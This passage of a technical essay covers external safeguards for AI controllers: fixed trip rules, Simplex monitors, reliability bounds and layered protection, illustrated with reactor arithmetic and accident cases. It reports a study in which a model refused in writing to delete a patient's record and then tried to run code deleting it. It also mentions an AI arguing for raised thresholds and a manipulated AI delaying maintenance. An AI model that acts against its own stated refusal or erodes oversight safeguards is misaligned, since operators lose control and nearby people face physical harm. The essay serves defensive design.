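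Retraining the AI also leaves a fixed rule unchanged, so the trip at 166 °C needs no new test after a model update, though it may need one after a change to the plant. If a new catalyst lets the reactor heat at 0.8 °C a second, the temperature can rise by 24 °C before the cooling takes effect, reaching 190 °C after a trip at 166 °C.

Persuasive text has no effect on the rule, because the rule has no input for text. Even if the reactor's AI argues that the coolant is unusually cold, the trip still only compares two numbers. A safety instruction in a language model's prompt gives much weaker protection. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave models access to files and asked them, among other things, to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run at temperature zero, the model refused in writing, then repeatedly read the database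 and finally tried to run code that would remove the record. Several other models behaved similarly. The study used only four digital tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of how often current models do this. But it does show that a model's written refusal can't replace a mechanism that blocks the action.

These advantages hold only if the rule's settings are protected and its measurements are trustworthy. The AI must have no means of changing the settings, and people must not raise a threshold merely because the AI gave a convincing reason. If a neural network estimates the free distance from camera images, engineers can still verify the braking formula, but not the distance estimate it uses. A laser scanner that measures distance directly avoids much of this problem.

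### Wrong, incomplete and over-strict rules

The best-known example of a faulty fixed rule is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose back down after the pilots raised it.

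The software used no machine learning and largely did what its designers had specified. Testing it against the specification could not have exposed the flaw, because relying on a single sensor was part of the specification. Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors, does not act if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

Fixed rules have a real advantage in that engineers can spot this kind of mistake in advance. An engineer who reads "act if this one sensor shows a steep angle" can ask what happens when the sensor fails, whereas a neural network with the same weakness has no such line to read. But this helps only if someone asks the question and has the power to act on the answer. Boeing corrected this rule only after two crashes.

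A rule can also be correct for every hazard it covers and still miss others. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion piece, describes a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse in 2018. More than 50 workers were treated on site, and 24 people went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system took no account of what it was carrying. The article argues that safety should depend on "defined, verifiable logic" instead of AI, yet its example shows that such logic protects only against the hazards its designers thought of. It recommends assessing each site before the robots arrive. This would probably identify aerosol cans as a hazard, though no assessment can list everything that might turn up in a warehouse.

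Staff may disable a rule that stops their work too often. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 160 °C and its sensor takes a reading every second, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The threshold of 166 °C is four standard deviations above normal, so only about one reading in 32,000 will cross it by chance. But the sensor takes 86,400 readings a day, so the reactor will trip needlessly two or three times a day.

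The engineers could require three high readings in a row. If the errors are independent, false trips from this cause will nearly disappear. The trip will then respond at least two seconds later, and the reactor can heat by another 0.8 °C in that time, so the engineers should lower the threshold to about 165 °C. Many over-strict rules can be improved this way without giving up much safety. Where they cannot, the plant has to accept the lost production or change the process. In either case, managers should watch for bypassed devices.

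### Hazards that depend on meaning

Some hazards are hard to express as conditions on measured quantities. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. Their example is a robot cleaning a kitchen, which should know, without being told, not to mix bleach with ammonia because the mixture releases a toxic gas.

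If someone hands the robot the wrong bottle, rules about speed, force and distance won't stop it from pouring the contents into a bucket that holds another chemical, because it can pour slowly, gently and without touching anyone. The engineers could add a rule against mixing the two, but the robot would have to recognise them first. The label may be missing, or someone may have refilled an old bottle with something else.

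A stricter rule could help, such as letting the robot open only bottles whose barcodes are on an approved list and never letting it use two cleaning products in the same bucket. This replaces a judgment about meaning with a measurement, but it makes the robot refuse many harmless bottles. The rule also fails if someone has refilled an approved bottle with a different product. The robot will also meet other hazards, such as a blanket on a heater or a peanut dish for a guest with an allergy. Sinha and his co-authors consider it infeasible to list them all, and suggest that the safeguards for a general-purpose robot may need an equally broad understanding of safety.

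### Language models as judges of safety

Language models have some of that understanding, and researchers have begun to measure it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large collection of test cases. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which includes 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. The best models scored lower, 74%, when judging how a proposed action would affect the risk.

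The models had more trouble following explicit physical rules. In another part of the test, the researchers gave a model a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked it to point to the pictured objects that the robot could safely handle. Across 164 such cases, models pointed to at least one forbidden object 38.6% to 75% of the time. Giving the models more computation before they answered reduced the errors. A fixed rule would prevent this mistake if the system had each object's weight, but a picture does not supply it.

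Longer tasks expose a different weakness. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) first asked nine models whether single household actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, were safe. They then had the models plan 243 complete tasks in simulated homes, with an average of 12 potential hazards per task. A safe plan existed for every task. The researchers also tried several kinds of help, including safety guidelines, worked examples and letting the model review its own plan.

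| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Tasks completed safely, no safety help | Tasks completed safely, best result with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Qwen3-32B was the best at judging single actions but completed fewer than a third of the tasks safely, partly because it often failed to complete them at all. Recognising a hazard when asked about it is evidently easier than avoiding many hazards during a household task. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test gave them a complete written description of each home, while a real robot has to work out much of that from its cameras.

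The models also sometimes erred by being too cautious. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but wrongly rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. At that rate, a robot would finish a 20-step task without a needless refusal less than 1% of the time (0.773²⁰). Robots in real homes should do better, because most steps there are further from any hazard than the test cases, but owners could still be tempted to switch such a guard off. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes the same conflict between finishing a task and noticing its risks, and proposes a separate model that only checks for hazards. However, this checker is also a learned model that engineers cannot verify exhaustively.

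The simulator in *CAPSafe* detected hazards with fixed rules. Each of its 41 hazard types combines an action, objects and their properties, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Given those properties, the simulator can apply the rules without error. So fixed rules can cover a good deal of household common sense once people have written it down and the robot knows the relevant facts. The team acknowledges that its list may omit rare hazards.

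Several research groups therefore let a language model select or write the rule and have a conventional program enforce it. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language module turns a person's instruction into a constraint by filling in a template. A vision module locates the objects mentioned in the instruction, and a filter then keeps the robot within the constraint while changing its commands as little as possible. The filter enforces the constraint explicitly, but the robot can still misinterpret the instruction or locate the wrong object. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) points out that a robot with a library of such constraints must also decide which ones apply to the scene in front of it.

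Commercial developers also use models for hazards that a simple sensor could detect. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work automatically once the area is clear. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes a test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These are the company's own claims. A scanner and a fixed rule can stop a robot when someone comes too close, so the model is more useful for hazards that require interpreting the scene, such as a person about to drink from a bottle of cleaning fluid.

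A learned judge is least dangerous when it can only add restrictions. If the household robot's language model flags a bottle as possibly containing ammonia, it should be able to stop the robot from pouring, even if the barcode is on the approved list. If the barcode is not on the list, the model's confidence that the bottle contains only water should not be enough for the robot to open it.

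## External controllers that can overrule the AI

A fixed rule protects equipment only if something other than the AI applies it. If the reactor's 166 °C trip were part of the AI's own program, one software fault could both send a dangerous feed command and disable the trip. Engineers therefore put such checks in an external controller, a device or program separate from the AI that can block or replace its commands. Blocking is enough for a feed valve, which can stay shut, but a drone falls if its motors receive no command. An external controller for such a machine also needs a fallback, a simpler and well-analysed way to control the machine after the AI's command is blocked.

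### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could install new control software on running equipment without having to trust the software. In a dissertation on Simplex, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

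*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, no matter who or what did the fast sorting.

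Physical commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a particular feed rate is the correct one. Simplex uses an easier test, which is whether the fallback could still keep the equipment safe after the command. It works in five steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out which states the equipment could reach before the next check if it carried out that command.
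3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the equipment safe from every one of those states.
4. If it could, the command passes unchanged.
5. If not, a switch gives control to the fallback.

Sha therefore lets a doubtful command pass, even if it is wasteful or plainly odd, as long as the fallback could recover from its effects.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the equipment within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that the set of recoverable states takes the system's inertia into account, so it is smaller than the set of states that break no limit. A car one metre from a wall at 50 km/h has not hit anything, but its state is not recoverable because no brake can stop it in time.

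Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions in which the older laws can stabilize it. Zheng and colleagues now propose Simplex as the layer that supervises machines built on large language and vision models while they run.

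Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works despite every fault the engineers have planned for. With an AI, engineers must also ensure that its commands reach the actuators only through the switch. If the reactor's feed valve also accepted commands directly from the AI, nothing proved about the monitor would apply to the valve.

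### The switching point in the reactor

The trip calculation showed that the reactor's emergency cooling, which takes 30 seconds to work, must start by 168 °C. Suppose the engineers set the external controller to start it at 165 °C, just before the hard-wired trip. This leaves 3 °C for sensor error.

The time between checks uses up part of that margin. If the controller checks the temperature once a second, the reactor can heat by 0.4 °C between checks, which leaves only 2.6 °C for the sensor. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common technique to account for this, in which engineers shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the controller checked only every ten seconds, the reactor could heat by 4 °C between checks, more than the whole margin.

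This controller assumes the fastest heating in every case, so it doesn't need to predict the effect of each feed command. A monitor that predicted those effects could let the reactor run hotter, but it would need a model of the reaction, which could be wrong. Jäger and colleagues describe intermediate methods in which engineers derive a switching formula in advance, so the monitor has little to calculate while the machine runs.

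Everything depends on the heating rate being right:

| Fastest heating | Rise in 30 seconds | Latest safe start | Peak if cooling starts at 165 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C a second | 12 °C | 168 °C | 177 °C |
| 0.5 °C a second | 15 °C | 165 °C | 180 °C |
| 0.8 °C a second | 24 °C | 156 °C | 189 °C |

If the reactor heated at 0.8 °C a second, the vessel would overheat even though the external controller started the cooling as specified. Even at 0.5 °C a second, there would be no margin. A proof that the software starts cooling at 165 °C would be valid in all three rows, so it can't replace measuring how fast the reactor can heat.

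In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby compares the limit in Simplex to a guardrail. When the system reaches it, a certified controller takes over. This guardrail no longer helps if an aircraft is damaged in flight, because the certified controller was designed for an intact aircraft. Rushby concludes that engineers would then have to verify the complex controller too. A new catalyst in the reactor creates the same problem, except that engineers can stop the plant and recalculate.

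### Returning control to the AI

If the fallback returned control to the AI as soon as the reactor cooled to 164.9 °C, the AI might heat it past 165 °C again within a second, and the two controllers would keep replacing each other. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that this switching can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. The paper therefore requires a dwell time, a minimum period in which the machine settles under the fallback before the AI may resume. The reactor's engineers might require ten minutes below 160 °C.

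Returning control to the AI automatically is appropriate when a small robot has drifted off its path, but a person must authorise the return after the reactor's emergency cooling because it is a restart after a trip. The engineers could reduce the number of trips by adding a milder fallback that takes over at a lower temperature and returns the feed to a well-tested rate. Control could then go back to the AI automatically.

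### Why simplicity changes the arithmetic

A small controller is easier to test on every input, as the trip program showed. It also makes a stronger claim about the whole system possible. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a fraction pA of the occasions when it is needed, which engineers call demands. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Let pB be the probability that it is not perfect. Then

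P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not affect whether A fails on today's demand.
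5. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore pA × pB.

Step 4 cannot be applied to two ordinary failure rates. Suppose two complex channels each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these rates suggests that both fail together once in a million demands. But suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each channel independently fails on a tenth of these, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each channel still fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, but the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times higher than the product of the two rates, because one channel's failure is a sign that the demand is difficult, which makes the other channel more likely to fail too. Knowing that a demand is difficult does not, however, change the probability that B was built with a fault.

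Perfection here also requires a correct specification, so the trip that engineers mistakenly specified at 186 °C would be imperfect no matter how well they had verified it.

The reasoning grew out of one author's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults, and its required probability of failure on demand was 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a regulator might accept high confidence, though not certainty, that its design has no faults.

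If the remaining doubt about the secondary system were 1 in 100, the bound for both systems together would be 1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system to show this would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. Multiplying the two separate figures requires only about 3,000 failure-free demands on the primary system, plus a convincing analysis of the simple secondary system.

### Uncertain estimates and false activations

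Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, which would affect the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term for faults common to both channels. With 1 in 100,000 for that term, 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel and 1 in 100 for the simple one, they get about 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, repeats the calculation with a simple channel that is ten times less likely to be imperfect. The result improves only to 1.1 in 100,000, because the common term stays the same.

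Another approach keeps the doubts separate. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The remaining 15% doubt is far larger than that failure probability.

The value of pB is the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection. Long testing helps less than one might expect, because a program with a tiny failure rate passes the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some small number ε. The bound becomes

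ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect. They give the example of a nuclear protection channel that faces 100 demands in its lifetime, for which ε = 1 in 10,000 means a 99% chance of never failing. That sounds almost perfect, but with the Sizewell-style figures the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. To keep most of the benefit, ε has to be much smaller.

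The product also leaves out false activations. Each added channel can shut the plant down needlessly, and a needless intervention is sometimes dangerous in itself. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor was designed to treat such readings as implausible and as evidence of an electronic fault, so it triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because implausible data were a poor sign of the fault.

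Engineers can also go too far in preventing false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two fuel computers could no longer send commands, but the system still rated it the healthier and left it in charge. A separate device measured the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings. An external controller for the reactor would have the same defect if its alarm were ignored unless the AI reported its own malfunction.

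For an AI that runs continuously, the bound becomes its rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the probability that the external controller is imperfect. Suppose the reactor's AI makes one dangerous error every 100 days, and the external controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a relevant fault. The average rate of unprotected errors is then at most one in 100,000 days, or about 274 years, excluding hardware failures and faults common to both. Testing the AI alone against a target of one dangerous error a century would take about 300 years, but 300 days of testing might be enough when combined with a thorough analysis of a small external controller.

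This is only an average, however. In the worst case the proof allows, the controller has a 999 in 1,000 chance of catching every error and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching none. Step 4 also needs care if engineers train the AI with the external controller running, because a gap in the controller may influence what the AI learns. The AI's errors could then be related to the controller's faults.

### A guarantee that survives a new AI

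Developers replace AI models often, and a plant cannot repeat its whole safety analysis each time. In a draft preprint from September 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues ask when a safety guarantee stays valid regardless of which AI proposes the actions. Their answer is mathematical, and they have not tested it on equipment.

They begin with a common kind of check that does not give such a guarantee. A gate tests each proposal separately, and a dangerous proposal has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If the AI keeps proposing until something passes, and every proposal is dangerous, the chance that one gets through in k attempts is

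1 − 0.95^k

This is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. It can happen without any bad intention on the AI's part, because many planners generate a range of options and use the first one that passes.

The figures assume that the gate's errors are independent. If one bad reading affects every test in the same way, the chance of at least one error stays at 5%. In the worst case, it reaches 50% after 10 attempts. Retrying therefore does not always increase the risk, but a 5% error rate per proposal does not guarantee a 5% error rate for the plant.

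Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the gate to compute the whole set of acceptable actions, independently of what the AI proposes, and to pass only proposals within it. A fixed rule such as "below 165 °C, accept any feed up to 100 kg a minute" defines such a set. If the chance that the set contains any dangerous action is 1%, no AI can get a dangerous proposal through more than 1% of the time, however often it tries and even if it knows the true state of the plant. Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker property of the gate gives this protection against every AI.

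Errors add up over a long run. If the set is wrong once in a million decisions and the reactor's AI makes 100 decisions a day, the bound is 3.65% a year, plus any remaining doubt about the fallback. Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate calculate the set by a deterministic method from a range of possible measurements, so that the calculation adds no random error to the uncertainty in the measurements. That range must cover all the measurements jointly. If 13 quantities each have a 95% range and their errors are independent, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time.

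The guarantee also requires that every action go through the gate, and that information from the AI never widen the set of acceptable actions. The AI may narrow that set, for example by suggesting a lower maximum feed for the reactor, which the gate can safely adopt. But if the gate skipped its check whenever the AI reported high confidence, an AI that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

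When these conditions hold, the plant can retrain or replace the AI without redoing the safety argument. A poor AI will trigger the fallback more often, which reduces production but not safety. This demands more of the engineers, because their figures must be right for any AI. The limit of 0.4 °C a second may hold for the present AI, which keeps the reactor warm. A new one might run it colder, which could let unreacted material build up and cause faster heating later. The external controller would have to prevent the build-up too, or the engineers would have to allow for the faster heating. Wan and colleagues assume that this kind of problem has already been solved, and their theory covers only one gate.

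### States that look the same

Even a well-designed gate is limited by what it can measure. Suppose a feed increase is safe if the coolant pipe is clear and dangerous if it is partly blocked. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the largest acceptable chance that the gate's set includes a dangerous action when the pipe is blocked, and β is the chance that the gate rejects the increase when the pipe is clear. The third term, δ, measures how much the readings differ between the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.

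If the readings are the same whether the pipe is blocked or clear, and the engineers accept a 1% chance that the gate allows an increase when the pipe is blocked, the gate must also refuse at least 99% of safe increases when the pipe is clear. With a pressure sensor that raises δ to 0.9, the gate might refuse as few as 9% of safe increases. Collecting more readings doesn't help if they are all the same in both states.

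A more sophisticated gate could not distinguish the two cases from those readings alone, and neither could an operator. Engineers can add a sensor that distinguishes them or design the pipe so that it cannot block. Otherwise, the plant has to either take only actions that are safe in both cases, such as holding the feed steady, or switch to the fallback.

### Letting the external controller use the AI's outputs

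A monitor with very little information has to stop the equipment often. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, argue in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that the monitor can sometimes use information from the AI. They note that safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit this when the information comes from software that nobody can verify.

This work builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for driverless cars. Its monitor uses laser measurements and a conventional program to find obstacles that the AI has missed. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least k·x + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. More distant obstacles must therefore be taller to guarantee detection, and this determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor does not take lanes into account, so it also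 brakes hard for a car parked beside the road.

Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the AI's estimate of where the lanes are. For an obstacle in the next lane, the car then only releases the throttle. The argument for allowing this is as follows:

1. The monitor guards against errors in the AI's obstacle detection.
2. Lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection, or the other way round.
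3. So an error in obstacle detection alone does not corrupt the lane information, and the monitor still catches it.
4. If lane detection fails, the car may drift into oncoming traffic anyway, and the original monitor gave no protection against that.
5. So using the lane information preserves the original guarantee.

By the same reasoning, the monitor should not use any output that the AI's obstacle detector relies on, since one error could then mislead both.

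In simulation, the researchers made the AI miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI without a monitor hit it in all 10 runs, while both monitored designs stopped every time. When it was in the next lane, the original design completed 1 of 10 routes and the new one completed 7, without a collision. The researchers also tested communication in the other direction, in which the monitor reports the obstacle to the AI and requests a new plan before overriding it. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. Retrying raises the risk with Wan and colleagues' 5% test, but not here, because the monitor applies a fixed check to the new plan.

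The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is only partly convincing. The original design did not guarantee safety after a lane error, but it would often have prevented a crash. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, a lane error leads to a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time if nothing catches it, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. The paper's formulas then give a crash risk of 20% with the original monitor, 40% with the new one and 60% with none. Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk in exchange for fewer needless stops.

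The added risk depends on how often the two outputs fail together. In the test, one neural network produced both from the same cameras and laser scanner, so low sun or heavy rain might affect both. The experiments assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. The design also breaks Wan and colleagues' rule, because the lane information lets the car do something the monitor would otherwise have blocked. Until there is good evidence on joint failures, it is safer to let the AI's outputs make a monitor stricter but not more lenient.

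### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer that used no machine learning. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. To produce X-rays, the machine needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for direct electron treatment, with a metal target and filter in its path. If an operator entered the wrong mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, the software could leave the strong beam on with nothing in its path to weaken it.

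The software also checked the position of the equipment, so a software fault could make the check fail too. In one accident, a counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero at the wrong moment, and the program skipped the check.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault but also had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and the fault blew fuses instead of overdosing patients. This is unusually direct evidence for external protection, although the machines also differed in other ways. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a separate circuit that switched off the beam if a single pulse was too strong.

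### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The person employed to take over was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking because of false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during that delay.

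The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, with separate software and sensors. Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving. The two radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Simplex requires engineers to set that priority in advance. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's simulations, but they suggest that an external controller already in the car would probably have saved her. Uber later removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on.

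### The F-16 ground-collision system

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that the main controller in a Simplex design can be a human pilot as well as a neural network. In the F-16 fighter, the pilot is the unverified controller. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or fail to notice the ground, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It applies the Simplex test of whether the fallback could still succeed, and intervenes only when it is almost too late for the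 manoeuvre to work. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a trainee in Arizona who fainted in a turn.

The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Pilots had reason to distrust a device that might take control in combat, and they would have switched off one that did so needlessly. Acting late made the system acceptable to pilots, but left little room for error in the map or in the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

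## How several safeguards combine, and how they fail together

A fighter aircraft has little room for safeguards beyond its pilot and one automatic system. A chemical plant can put several between an AI's error and an accident, so that if one fails, another may still prevent the accident. Engineers estimate the benefit by multiplying a few probabilities, but this can greatly overstate it if the safeguards tend to fail together.

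### Layer of protection analysis

The chemical industry's usual quick method is layer of protection analysis. It starts with the frequency of dangerous demands, meaning situations that will end in an accident unless a safeguard acts. Analysts multiply this by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

accident frequency = demand frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Suppose the reactor's AI makes one dangerous error a year, and the external controller, the hard-wired trip and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. The expected number of burst vessels a year is

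1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million years.

A safeguard counts as a layer only if it could stop the accident by itself, if engineers can test it, and if its failures are unrelated to whatever started the emergency and to failures of the other layers. The relief valve counts as a layer against a burst but not against a toxic release, because it protects the vessel by letting material out. The operator does not count here, because analysts commonly want at least ten minutes for an operator to respond, and a reactor heating at the maximum rate from 150 °C leaves 45 seconds. The operator may still act in time, but the calculation should not rely on it.

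The safety standard IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). It uses one scale for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
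| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The rating covers the whole function from sensor to valve. If a trip's sensor fails on 0.4% of demands, its circuit on 0.1% and its valve on 0.5%, the trip fails on about 1%, and a better circuit would hardly help. The standard also prescribes how carefully engineers must specify and check the function at each level, because no one can look up a failure rate for a design mistake.

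### Failures with a common cause

Now suppose the external controller and the trip read the same temperature sensor, and 10% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail on a demand is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

instead of 0.0001. Accidents become about eleven times as frequent, or one in roughly 92,500 years. Nearly all of the joint failures now come from the shared cause, so another device on the same sensor would only reduce the figure to 0.00100. A separate sensor that cut the shared portion to 1% would reduce it to about 0.0002.

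The risk is greater if the AI uses that sensor too. When the sensor reads 20 °C too low, the AI calculates that there is spare capacity and raises the feed, while the controller and the trip receive the same low reading. Only the relief valve then protects the vessel. If 5% of the AI's dangerous errors arise this way, the vessel bursts about once in 2,000 years (1 × 0.05 × 0.01).

Safeguards can also share a maintenance schedule. Koelemij warns that a manipulated AI could erode a plant's safety through changes that each look plausible, such as delayed maintenance. Suppose an AI that plans maintenance stretched the test interval of all three layers from one year to five. Each layer, like the shut-off valve, would fail about five times as often when needed, and accidents would become about 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as frequent.

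Assessors also have to allow for shared causes of failure that nobody has identified. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes a real protection system with two software channels that needed a failure probability of at most 1 in a million. Its engineers reached that figure by multiplying the probabilities they claimed for each channel, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. They argued that both claims were cautious enough to make up for any modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that cautious claims about each channel do not show how strongly the channels' failures are linked.

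They ask the assessor for a number instead: the doubt d that the channels fail together more often than independent ones would. If pA is the smaller of the two failure probabilities, then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB × (1 − d) + pA × d

For the reactor's controller and trip, a 10% doubt gives a bound of 0.00109, almost the same as with the shared sensor. Testing can reduce the bound. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, with the same 10% doubt, it falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 48,000 after 2,000 demands without a failure. The Littlewood-Rushby bound avoids the problem because it applies to systems in which one channel is so simple that it may have no faults.

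### An AI that needs stopping often

The multiplication also assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. Take the shut-off valve that sticks once in 50 years and gets a yearly test, and suppose it is the only safeguard. If demands arrive at random, and technicians repair the valve whenever a test or an accident reveals a fault, the results are:

| Demands a year | Accidents by the simple formula | More exact figure |
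|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One in 1,000 years | One in about 1,030 years |
| 1 | One in 100 years | One in about 136 years |
| 10 | One in 10 years | One in about 56 years |
| 100 | One a year | One in about 51 years |

At 100 demands a year, the formula greatly overestimates the number of accidents, because the valve cannot let through more accidents than it has breakdowns. Yearly testing also loses its value, because the next demand arrives about four days after the valve sticks, usually long before the technician. The accident rate then depends on how often the valve breaks, which is why IEC 61508 switches to failures per hour. The AI in the earlier calculations makes a dangerous error every 100 days, or 3.65 demands a year, which is already above the threshold for that switch.

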